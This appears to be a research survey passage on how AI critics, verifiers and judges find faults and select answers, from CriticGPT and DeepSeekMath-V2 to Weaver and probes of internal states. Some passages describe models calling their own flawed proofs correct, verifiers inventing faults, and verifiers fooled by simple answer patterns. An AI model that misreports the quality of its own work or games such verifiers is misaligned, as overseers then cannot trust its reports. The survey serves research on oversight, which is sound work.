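A critique names a specific fault in a solution, which a person or another model can then check. A score of 3 out of 10 doesn't identify the fault, so checking the score could mean solving the problem again. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim plus a witness, meaning enough evidence to test the claim, such as a counterexample or a failing test. In the competition problem about the smallest value of xyz, many solutions wrongly gave 576. A critique could list three positive numbers that satisfy the equations and multiply to 1/576, and a reader could confirm in a minute that 576 is not the smallest value.

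Critiques might help people judge answers, help a selector choose from a pool of answers, or help a model improve through training. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

### Helping people find faults in summaries

The approach goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), at OpenAI. They trained models to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticize the summaries. Each model learned six tasks together from human examples:

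| Task | The model is given | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | a question | an answer |
| Critiqueability | a question and an answer | whether the answer has a flaw |
| Critique | a question and an answer | a description of a flaw |
| Helpfulness | a question, an answer and a critique | whether the critique is valid and useful |
| Refinement with a critique | a question, an answer and a critique | a better answer |
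| Direct refinement | a question and an answer | a better answer |

In one example, the model's summary of a story about a hardworking king called Steve places it in a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game, and the refined answer adds that the kingdom is in Minecraft.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques help people by asking annotators to find as many faults as they could in each summary. Some annotators worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the best model. The summaries came from that model, from people doing the task honestly, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

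Annotators with help found about 50% more faults than those working alone and took about as long. They found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

The extra faults people found with help were mostly real, though many were minor. People who see eight complaints might accept bad ones, but the misleading summaries provide a check because their writers knew what they had hidden. Annotators found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers also judged 71% of the faults found with help to be valid, about the same as the 73% of those found without help.

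Finding more faults does not necessarily lead to choosing better answers. In an earlier experiment, Saunders and colleagues had annotators compare answers and used the combined opinion of five people as the ground truth. Critiques written by people significantly improved the comparisons, but critiques written by models improved them only slightly, and that improvement could have been noise.

### Recognizing a poor answer and explaining why

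A model might recognize that an answer is poor without being able to explain the fault. Saunders and colleagues measured this with three scores:

- G (generator) is the average quality of a single answer.
- D (discriminator) is the quality of the better of two answers according to the model's critiqueability score.
- C (critique) is the quality of the better of two answers according to how severe a fault the model's critique finds in each. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how serious the fault is.

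The GD gap is D minus G, the GC gap is C minus G, and the CD gap is D minus C. The GD gap is therefore a selection gain with a pool of two. A positive CD gap means that choosing answers by the model's scores gives better answers than choosing them by its explanations.

Suppose a model answers correctly half the time. Two independent answers are both correct 25% of the time, and exactly one is correct 50% of the time, so a perfect selector would reach 75%. If selecting by critiqueability score finds the correct answer in 80% of the mixed pairs, D is 25% + 40%, or 65%. If selecting with critiques finds it in 70% of them, C is 25% + 35%, or 60%. The GD gap is then 15 points, the GC gap 10 and the CD gap 5.

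On summaries, the CD gap was positive and showed no clear trend across five models of increasing ability. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own work, but their ability to explain faults didn't catch up with their ability to recognize poor answers. The gap was also positive on 3SAT, where a critique has to name a condition that the answer breaks, but negative on six-digit addition and on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

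A checker helped with the critiques but not with the critiqueability score, so the negative gaps don't necessarily mean that these models explained faults better than they recognized them. The checker was a person for summaries and a program with access to the ground truth for the artificial tasks.

Suppose a pair contains one correct sum and one wrong one, and the model must criticize both, even if it sees nothing wrong. If it correctly identifies the wrong digit in the wrong sum 60% of the time, and the checker upholds those critiques but always rejects the critique of the correct sum, then the checker's verdicts pick the correct sum in those 60% of pairs and, by chance, in half of the rest, or 80% in total. Without the checker, the model would have to judge which of its two critiques was valid.

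C therefore measures how well a model can suggest faults for someone else to check. This measure is useful if people will do the checking, but it overstates how well the model could judge alone. Saunders and colleagues expected the negative gaps to disappear if the model's own helpfulness score replaced the checker, but they did not test this on the artificial tasks.

They did try such a replacement in a related test, where the model had to tell honest summaries from misleading ones. It wrote several critiques of each summary and used the highest helpfulness score among them as a sign that the summary was bad. Writing more critiques improved the results, but this method never did as well as the direct critiqueability score, perhaps because the helpfulness score favored trivial complaints over serious ones.

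### Finding bugs in code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied critiques of programs instead of summaries and trained their critic with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. The critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4-family model that started from the same checkpoint as the version of ChatGPT in the experiments. They then trained it separately on human ratings, so it is closer to a trained verifier than to a model judging its own work.

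Most of the training data came from deliberate sabotage:

1. A paid contractor adds a subtle bug to a program written by ChatGPT and describes it. An existing critic should miss the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractor rates several critiques of the altered program.
3. A reward model learns to predict these ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

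Inserting a bug into a program gives raters something definite to look for. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unaltered programs, raters agreed with each other less and the critics did much worse.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers from the same pool of contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. ChatGPT also caught more than the reviewers did, without any special training as a critic. By a rough extrapolation, a model trained like ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT on inserted bugs. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. That smaller advantage is probably a better guide to ordinary use, but people had already noticed all of these natural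 mistakes once, so the test leaves out the ones that everybody misses.

The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Training reduced this, but the models still invented many more bugs than people did. A critic that makes more comments is more likely to catch a bug and also more likely to invent one. Suppose each comment has a 30% chance of identifying the inserted bug and a 20% chance of being false. If the comments are independent, two of them catch the bug 51% of the time and include a false claim 36% of the time. With four comments, these figures rise to 76% and 59%.

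McAleese and colleagues control this trade-off with a search over possible critiques. The critic has to start a comment by quoting a piece of the code, and it writes four continuations. The reward model keeps the best two, and the process repeats for four rounds, producing 28 critiques in all. The final choice has the highest value of

reward score + bonus × number of comments

If one critique has two comments and a reward of 1.0, and another has five comments and a reward of 0.7, a bonus of 0.05 per comment favors the shorter one by 1.10 to 0.95. A bonus of 0.2 per comment favors the longer one by 1.7 to 1.4. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would produce the best training data.

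The clearest evidence that critics help people judge comes from contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments. They found about as many problems as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. At a given rate of false claims, contractors working with CriticGPT were more thorough than any of the models working alone.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again, this time with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second annotator rated flawless answers without critiques, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Part of this difference comes from selection, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

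### When people rely on the critic

An invented fault costs a reader time and can lead to a wrong correction. OpenAI's later code reviewer therefore reports fewer possible problems. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say that a comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

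If a real bug would waste an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes ten more, the comment is worthwhile when its chance of being right is above 21%. If the bug would waste only ten minutes, that chance must be above 75%.

The reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs, so it has evidence that CriticGPT lacked. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for changes written by people. The reviewer and the coding agent share an underlying model, so the lower rate might mean that the reviewer has trouble with the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. But programmers may also respond differently to comments on code they didn't write.

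In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found more of the bugs in human code than in Codex's code, and its results on Codex's code fell faster when it had less time to think. This fits the earlier evidence that models overlook their own mistakes.

Trębacz and colleagues also warn that programmers may take a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied another kind of AI help, in which raters used an assistant to check factual claims. Seeing the assistant's verdict helped them when it was right but hurt them when it was wrong. Seeing only the evidence and search results also helped when the verdict was right, but did no harm when it was wrong. This supports showing people a fault they can check, without a verdict.

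*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance on 122 questions where the AI model had low confidence. One form of help raised human accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right. On those it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), however, people reviewing court cases gained more from the assistant's correct advice than they lost by following its mistakes.

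### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the check on the verifier

People can't check every critique during the training of a large model. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a second model to do it. They wanted a verifier for mathematical proofs, where there may be no final answer to compare with a key. Experts scored proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the verifier learned to write an analysis followed by a score. At first, its reward was

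1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A verifier could earn the full reward for scoring a bad proof 0 even if it had invented the fault. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's written analyses too, and used those grades to train a meta-verifier that checks whether the faults in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score based on an invented fault earns little or nothing.

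The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores stayed equally accurate, so better explanations didn't make it a better judge of whether a proof was correct. The meta-verifier that graded the analyses also supplied the training signal, so the measured improvement may be somewhat too high.

When a second model checks the reported faults, judgments no longer have to be combined by majority vote. Suppose one reading of a proof catches a real error 30% of the time. A majority vote of 11 independent readings would miss the error 92% of the time, as in the earlier example of a judge that is usually wrong about a pair. But at least one of the 11 would catch it 98% of the time, and if the meta-verifier can confirm that fault, the confirmed fault can outweigh all the readings that missed it.

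Confirming each reported fault is essential, because reading a proof more times also turns up more false faults. If each reading of a correct proof has a 10% chance of producing a false fault, 11 independent readings have a 69% chance of producing at least one.

Shao and colleagues used this idea to label new proofs automatically. They collected many analyses of each proof and had the meta-verifier vote on every reported fault. If the vote confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1. Otherwise, they discarded the proof or sent it to an expert. In the last two rounds of training, these labels completely replaced new human labels.

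They also trained the model that writes proofs to assess its own work. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The new reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × quality of self-analysis

The verifier supplies the proof score. The model earns more for admitting a fault in its proof than for hiding it, and more still for fixing it. A worthless proof that the model calls perfect earns 0, while the same proof with an honest and accurate analysis earns 0.24. A proof with a small gap earns 0.62 if the model reports the gap correctly, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

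### Blind spots in proof checking

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a single model that writes, analyzes and revises its own proofs. In its highest-compute setting, it starts with 64 proofs of each problem and writes 64 analyses of each proof. It revises the best proofs in response to the analyses, for up to 16 rounds, and stops early if a proof passes all 64 analyses. Human experts graded its top-ranked proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

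NVIDIA used a similar method at the 2026 Olympiad. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used three versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model. It started with 384 proofs per problem, and two of the versions each judged every proof eight times. A proof passed only if all 16 judgments rated it perfect. Otherwise, the system used the critiques to guide another round of writing. It scored 30 out of 42 points, one above the gold-medal cut-off.

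The system received full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its own verifiers had estimated a total of about 32 points, as did an independent panel of models that graded the proofs afterwards. All of the extra points came from the two problems it had failed to solve. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot, and having the models read a proof more times doesn't help if they never catch the error.

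Seeing earlier versions of a proof can also affect a critic's verdict. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system for open mathematical problems in which one critic followed a proof through its revisions. On one problem, that critic accepted incomplete versions at seven stages, while a fresh critic rejected them all. The critics also accepted a wrong proof for another problem. On a third problem, they kept rejecting a proof that human referees judged correct apart from minor revisions.

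*AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the largest recent test of proof critics, scores a critic's verdicts separately from its reasons. Kong, Wu and colleagues had experts analyze 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Each critic had to accept or reject a proof and explain why. A second model compared the explanation with the expert's, and this second model agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time.

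| Critic | Accepts valid proofs | Rejects invalid proofs | Rejects them for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected far fewer invalid proofs, but its reasons for rejecting them were nearly always right. A correct rejection helps a selector whatever the reason, so GPT-5.5 is more useful for selection. If half the proofs in a pool are valid, 75% of those GPT-5.5 accepts will be valid, compared with 61% for Claude. A person who has to act on the critiques might prefer Claude's. Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which another verifier had wavered, so all these critics would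 probably do better on ordinary proofs.

Noticing a problem seems to be harder than locating it on some everyday tasks too. *RPCBench* (2026) gave models requests for recommendations that contained a false premise. Without a prompt to look for it, GPT-5.5 noticed the problem 59.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 60.0%. When the models noticed it, they scored about 0.9 out of 1 for locating it.

### Choosing from a pool

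Shao and colleagues tested selection on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 Olympiad. Their model wrote and revised 32 proofs of each problem and gave every final proof a score. The proofs it rated highest were clearly better than its average proof. Self-evaluation did produce a selection gain, but the size of the gain is uncertain because proof quality was judged by their own verifier, which the model had learned to agree with. They don't report how often the model passed over a better proof, so the selection gap is unknown.

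*RTLC* (2026) reports a small test on questions with known answers. A model wrote ten verdicts on which of two responses was better, then read all ten, listed their strengths and weaknesses, and wrote a final verdict. The final verdict differed from the majority vote on 24 questions and was right on 18 of them. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. When writing a critique, the model can choose a verdict because of a strong argument that appears only once, whereas a majority vote counts only the verdicts. The overall gain was modest because the two methods disagreed on so few questions.

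Criticizing answers one at a time works less well. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) compared selectors on eight answers to each problem in GSM-Plus, a set of math word problems. The recovered shares below are calculated from its figures.

| Selector | Selected accuracy | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 49.1% | 0% |
| Critic that scores each answer separately | 62.8% | 40% |
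| Most common answer | 66.9% | 52% |
| Judge that compares pairs | 75.5% | 77% |
| Oracle | 83.6% | 100% |

The critic did worse than a vote because it gave its top score to more than one answer on 92.6% of the questions. With only two answers to choose from, it gave both the same score on 55.6%. The table compares ways of judging, not self-evaluation, but it fits the earlier finding that models judge better when they can compare answers.

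Writing out a judgment can also make a verifier easier to fool. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, reports that simple patterns in an answer deceived text-generating verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while verifiers that produce only a score resisted them. So a critique doesn't guarantee a better choice, and the best evidence that it helps comes from methods that compare several candidates or check the faults separately.

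### Training with critiques

A critique can also guide a revision. The revised answer is new, so it may be correct even if every answer in the original pool was wrong. Better results after revision therefore don't show that a model has become better at choosing.

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to help another model revise its programs successfully. Both models started as Qwen2.5-Coder. The critic first learned from example critiques written with access to test results. Then, in reinforcement learning, it earned a reward whenever its critique led the other model to write a program that passed the tests. The critic had no access to tests during evaluation.

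These are their results on CodeContests. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

| Feedback | Solved | Fixed by revision | Broken by revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Critique by the untrained model | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Critic trained on examples | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| The same critic, three rounds | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |

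The untrained model's critiques of its own programs did almost as much harm as good. *DeepCritic* (2025) found that critics without special training often write brief comments that repeat the solution's own reasoning, which may explain this.

Xie and colleagues also measured how well each critic told working programs from broken ones, using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Learning from examples raised the score from 61.2 to 68.6 but didn't increase the number of problems solved. Reinforcement learning then raised the score only to 69.1 but led to many more problems being solved. The critic's judgment therefore improved mostly in the first stage of training, and its advice mostly in the second. *Critique-RL* (2025) deliberately separates these stages, training a critic first to tell right answers from wrong ones and then to make useful suggestions.

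Further rounds of revision bring smaller gains. In the first round, revisions based on the trained critic's advice fixed 5.1% of wrong programs and broke 10.8% of correct ones. At those rates, the model would have solved 17.8% of the problems after three rounds, but it solved 15.15%, probably because the remaining problems were harder.

A critique also helps more when it fits the answer and the model that wrote it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) had Qwen3-8B revise its writing using different critics. A critic trained for that model raised its WritingBench score by 3.63 points, while critics trained for two smaller models raised it by 2.29 and 2.75. In another test, critiques of the text being revised beat the strongest control by 1.77 points, so the gain didn't come merely from having a second try.

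The model that wrote an answer can also learn to use criticism better. *ReCrit* (2026) trains a model according to how its answer changes after feedback. For Qwen3.5-4B, this raised average accuracy after criticism from 38.15% to 51.49%, compared with 41.71% for an earlier method that also trained on critiques. Most of this advantage came from better use of feedback, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would answer without any.

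Evidence that critiques improve a model's first answers is harder to find. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs in training data would lead to better models, but they did not train a model to test this. They also warned that a critic could give human ratings a new, consistent bias. DeepSeekMath-V2 became very good at proofs, but Shao and colleagues did not compare it with a model trained without the meta-verifier or the reward for self-analysis.

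Moshkov and colleagues dropped the self-analysis reward when they trained one of their Nemotron models, and its proofs still improved rapidly, with GPT-5.5 as an outside judge. During that reinforcement learning, the proof-writing model received the verifier's score but not its written critique.

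## How far do trained verifiers, panels of verifiers and outside checks close the gap?

A selector needs only a score for each answer, not a critic's written account of its faults. Researchers can train a model to give that score if they have enough answers marked right or wrong. A team at OpenAI did this in 2021, the same year as the Codex experiment.

### Learning from labelled answers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K and used its 7,500 training problems to build a verifier:

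1. Train a GPT-3 model on the problems for two passes, so that it learns to write solutions.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each problem, and mark a solution correct if its final answer matches the key.
3. Train a second model on these 750,000 marked solutions to predict the chance that a solution is correct.

On a new problem, the system samples 100 solutions and returns the one the verifier rates highest. The first step stops after two passes because longer training makes the solutions less varied. Single-sample accuracy keeps rising with longer training, but oracle accuracy with 100 samples soon falls, so the verifier more often has no correct solution to choose.

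With a verifier, a model of 6 billion parameters did slightly better than one of 175 billion that answered each question once. OpenAI reported that its system scored 55% on problems where a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. The verifier didn't help when the training set was small, probably because it memorized the final answers.

Two other results suggest that the verifier had learned fairly shallow signs of correctness. A large model with a small verifier did much better than a small model with a large verifier, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier relied on coarse patterns. Accuracy rose as the verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then fell, an early case of overoptimisation.

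Trained verifiers have improved since then, but how much they help still varies a lot. One verifier reads a patch and predicts a test report without running any code. *SWE-World* (2026) reports that choosing among eight patches with it raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two older trained verifiers reached only 59.4% and 59.6%. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reports smaller gains with other verifiers, at most 7.9% with 32 attempts, and a substantial gap to the oracle.

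The most striking result comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) considers only puzzles with both correct and wrong answers among 32 samples. Voting picked a wrong answer on 24.7% of these puzzles, and a trained verifier did so on 3.1%. But a few lines of code can check a Countdown answer perfectly, so nobody needs a trained verifier for this task.

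Some newer trained verifiers read many answers together, as V1 and SCORPIO do without training. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026), the advantage over a verifier that reads one answer at a time was larger with 16 or more answers. *SWE-RM* (2025) argues that a verifier that also supplies a training reward should not only make a good top pick but also separate right from wrong answers throughout the ranking and give well-calibrated scores.

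### Weaver: estimating accuracy from agreement

Labels are expensive but many verifiers already exist, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined 33 reward models and language-model judges in a system called Weaver. Simply averaging their scores works badly because some are much better than others, so Weaver estimates how accurate each one is, mostly from how often it agrees with the rest.

A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and each verifier is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers. Define a verifier's skill as twice its accuracy minus 1, so a coin flip has a skill of 0 and a perfect verifier a skill of 1. If the verifiers make their errors independently, then for any two of them

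2 × (share of answers on which they agree) − 1 = skill of one × skill of the other

Suppose verifiers A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. The products of their skills are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, which is the square of A's skill. A therefore has a skill of 0.8 and an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation, which needs no marked answers, gives an accuracy of 80% for B and 60% for C.

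The agreement rates would be the same if all three verifiers were wrong as often as they are now right, because a skill of −0.8 also gives 0.64 when squared. Weaver therefore relies on the assumption that most of its verifiers do better than chance.

Weaver then weights each verdict by the verifier's accuracy. If A accepts an answer that B and C reject, a majority vote would reject it, but the weighted verdicts give odds of 9 × ¼ × ⅔ = 1.5 that it is correct, or a 60% chance.

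The full method allows for different error rates on correct and wrong answers and fits them to all pairs of verifiers at once. It also turns every score into a yes or no and drops verifiers that accept or reject nearly everything.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The table shows averages over four benchmarks, one of mathematics and three of multiple-choice questions. The recovered shares are calculated from their figures.

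| Selector | Accuracy | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 68.4% | 0% |
| Self-verification | 66.9% | −6% |
| Unweighted average of ten reward models | 69.1% | 3% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% | 16% |
| Top-ranked single reward model | 72.7% | 18% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 82% |
| Oracle | 91.9% | 100% |

Only the self-verification row tests self-evaluation. The average printed in that row doesn't match its four benchmark scores, which average 68.2%. By either average, the model gained nothing from judging its own answers.

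Weaver leaves a gap of only 4.2 points, but it needs some labels to estimate what share of answers is correct and to set the cut-offs for accepting an answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used labels for about 1% of the questions, taken from the test set. In one of their comparisons, average accuracy was 79.0% with a fixed cut-off, 84.5% with labels for 1% of questions and 87.5% with labels for 5%. In another comparison, it was 87.5% with labels for only 1%.

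They also tried sorting questions into groups by difficulty and fitting Weaver separately to each group. This version uses true labels, because it defines difficulty as the actual share of correct answers, so nobody could use it on new questions. It added about 1 point for the 70-billion-parameter model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list the 87.7% as a result without groups, but elsewhere they give 85.8% for the same setup. If 85.8% is correct, the recovered share would be 74%.

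Results were much weaker with small models. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers and the verifiers had at most 8 billion parameters, single-sample accuracy was about 47%, Weaver reached 70.0% and the oracle reached 97.4%. Weaver therefore recovered 45% of the difference between single-sample accuracy and the oracle, leaving a gap of 27 points. Some of that gap comes from lucky guesses. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, the small model was right 28% of the time, barely above chance, yet the oracle scored 95.2%.

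The calculation also assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent. If two verifiers tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often than their accuracy justifies, and Weaver gives both too much weight. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found diminishing gains from adding verifiers, which they attributed to shared biases on hard questions.

Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter scorer to imitate Weaver's combined scores. The scorer kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy on GPQA Diamond and cut the computation per question from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion operations).

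### When the judge could solve the task itself

An outside judge may choose well because it can work out the answer itself and then look for a match. The models that Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested as judges include QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length and could probably have answered many of the questions on its own. If the judges did this, part of Weaver's gain would come from solving the questions again.

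Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, provide figures that allow a direct comparison. They had three models attempt 100 command-line tasks 32 times each, then had every model rate every attempt separately from a log of its commands and their output. Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B are small, and GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. These are the recovered shares, with self-evaluation on the diagonal:

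| Judge | Attempts by Qwen3.5-9B | Attempts by Tmax-9B | Attempts by GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28% | 22% | 31% |
| Tmax-9B | 31% | 23% | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53% | 72% | 74% |

The small models judged attempts badly no matter which model had written them, so difficulty spotting their own mistakes can't be the main reason for their poor judgments. On one task from a harder set, only one of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts succeeded. Qwen rated 31 of the 32 as successes, while GLM-5.2 identified the one that worked.

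Using GLM-5.2 to judge Qwen's attempts raised the success rate on the 100 tasks from 42.0% to 64.6%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 72.8% of the time when it attempted the tasks itself with a single try. On the harder set, the success rate was 44.0% when GLM-5.2 judged Qwen's attempts and 62.3% when it made a single attempt itself. Anyone with access to GLM-5.2 would therefore have gotten better results by giving it the task than by having it judge 32 attempts by a weaker model.

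*Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a paper on questions about videos, recommends comparing how well a verifier selects answers with how well it answers the questions itself before using it. If it does no better by selecting, it should answer instead, which also takes less compute because it doesn't have to read the candidates. On the paper's main test, selection was worthwhile only when voting fell short of the best achievable score and the verifier was clearly stronger than the model that wrote the candidates and came from a different model family.

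GLM-5.2's results on its own attempts are the best recent evidence for self-evaluation. Its success rate rose from 72.8% to about 87%, which recovered 74% of the headroom below the oracle score of 92.0%. On the harder set it recovered 52%. It had an advantage over a judge of written mathematics, because it could see error messages and the output of any tests the agent ran in the logs.

A weaker model can still help choose among a stronger model's answers. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task in Terminal-Bench V2. This raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect choice would have reached 92.1%, so the verifier closed 38% of the gap.

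Kwok and colleagues' method reduces ties by averaging the scores a judge might give, weighted by their probabilities. An ordinary judge gives only its most likely score, so an answer with a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4 gets a 5, and so does one with a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4. Averaging gives 4.9 and 4.6. In one case, the judge compared a correct and an incorrect attempt 100 times. With ordinary scores from 1 to 5, it rated the correct attempt higher 12 times and gave a tie 88 times. If a coin flip settled the ties, it would pick correctly about 56 times. Averaged scores favored the correct attempt 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on a 20-point scale.

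On SWE-bench Verified, the pool for each problem contained one patch from each of three models. The judge's selections raised the score from an average of 76.1% to 78.2%, a recovered share of 25%. Always taking the patch from Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three, would have scored 76.8%, only 1.4 points less than the judge's selections.

### Reading correctness from internal states

The information a selector needs may already be inside the model that wrote the answers. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for it in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each layer, a model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers. The researchers gave each model pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same task, subtracted one list from the other, and found the direction in which these differences varied most. A new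 program's score is how far its list points in that direction.

In their first test, each model had to find the one correct program among four. On BigCodeBench, a set of realistic programming tasks, scores from the model's internal states identified it 50% to 56% of the time. Asking the model how correct each program was, or whether it was correct, identified it 24% to 41% of the time.

This suggests that the models had information about correctness that their outputs did not reflect, but the direction may partly separate reference code from typical model output. The correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, while the three wrong ones came from other language models. Mean log-probability picked the correct program only about 5% of the time, far below the 25% expected by chance. The models clearly assigned lower probability to the reference solutions than to the wrong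 programs, so favoring less probable code would have worked well.

A second test avoids this problem, because each model ranked ten programs that it had written itself. These are the shares of 121 HumanEval problems solved by the top-ranked program:

| Model | One sample at low temperature | Random pick from ten | Asking the model | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 34.7% | 38.0% | 33.9% | 41.3% |
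| Qwen | 85.1% | 64.5% | 26.4% | 85.1% |
| CodeLlama | 41.3% | 35.5% | 31.4% | 35.5% |
| OpenCoder | 78.5% | 76.9% | 64.5% | 80.2% |

The last two columns give the better of two prompts and the best of three sets of example pairs. Using the models' internal states worked better than asking the models in every case, often by a wide margin, so the models seem to contain some information about correctness that is missing from their stated verdicts. Ribeiro and Devanbu acknowledge that this information could reflect an understanding of the code's logic or surface patterns that tend to go with correct code.

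The method did little to produce better programs. It clearly beat a single low-temperature sample only for Mistral, and by only eight problems. Results also depended heavily on the example pairs. With one set, Qwen scored 28.1% instead of 85.1%. On BigCodeBench, Qwen and OpenCoder did worse with this selection than with a single low-temperature sample.

Like the classifier that Gekhman and colleagues trained on obscure facts, this one learned from labelled examples, though as few as five pairs were sometimes enough. Researchers use the labels to find the relevant information in the model's internal states. A model judging itself has no such labels, and its success would depend on training it to report what those states already contain.

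### Writing a new answer from several

All the selectors discussed so far return one of the answers in the pool, and *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) makes this part of its definition of selection. They therefore can't exceed oracle accuracy. That limit doesn't apply to a model that reads several answers and writes a new one, or that revises an answer after a critique.

Suppose a problem has two independent halves, and each answer gets each half right 30% of the time. Only 9% of answers are entirely correct, so a pool of four contains a correct one 31% of the time. But 58% of the time, the pool contains a correct version of both halves, possibly in different answers. A model that always recognized and combined the correct halves would therefore solve the problem 58% of the time, compared with 31% for a perfect selector.

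A well-known version is Recursive Self-Aggregation, which Venkatraman and colleagues introduced in 2025. As Buvanesh and colleagues describe it, the model draws a small random group of answers from the pool and writes an improved answer based on them. It repeats this with other random groups until it has filled a new pool, then starts again from that pool.

A model that merges answers into new ones can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and later rounds then build on the mistake, whereas a selector that misses a correct answer leaves it in the pool. When Buvanesh and colleagues ran Recursive Self-Aggregation, accuracy fell as the pools grew, even though larger starting pools were more likely to contain a correct answer. Adding SCORPIO's ratings reversed the decline and improved accuracy on programming problems by 11 points.

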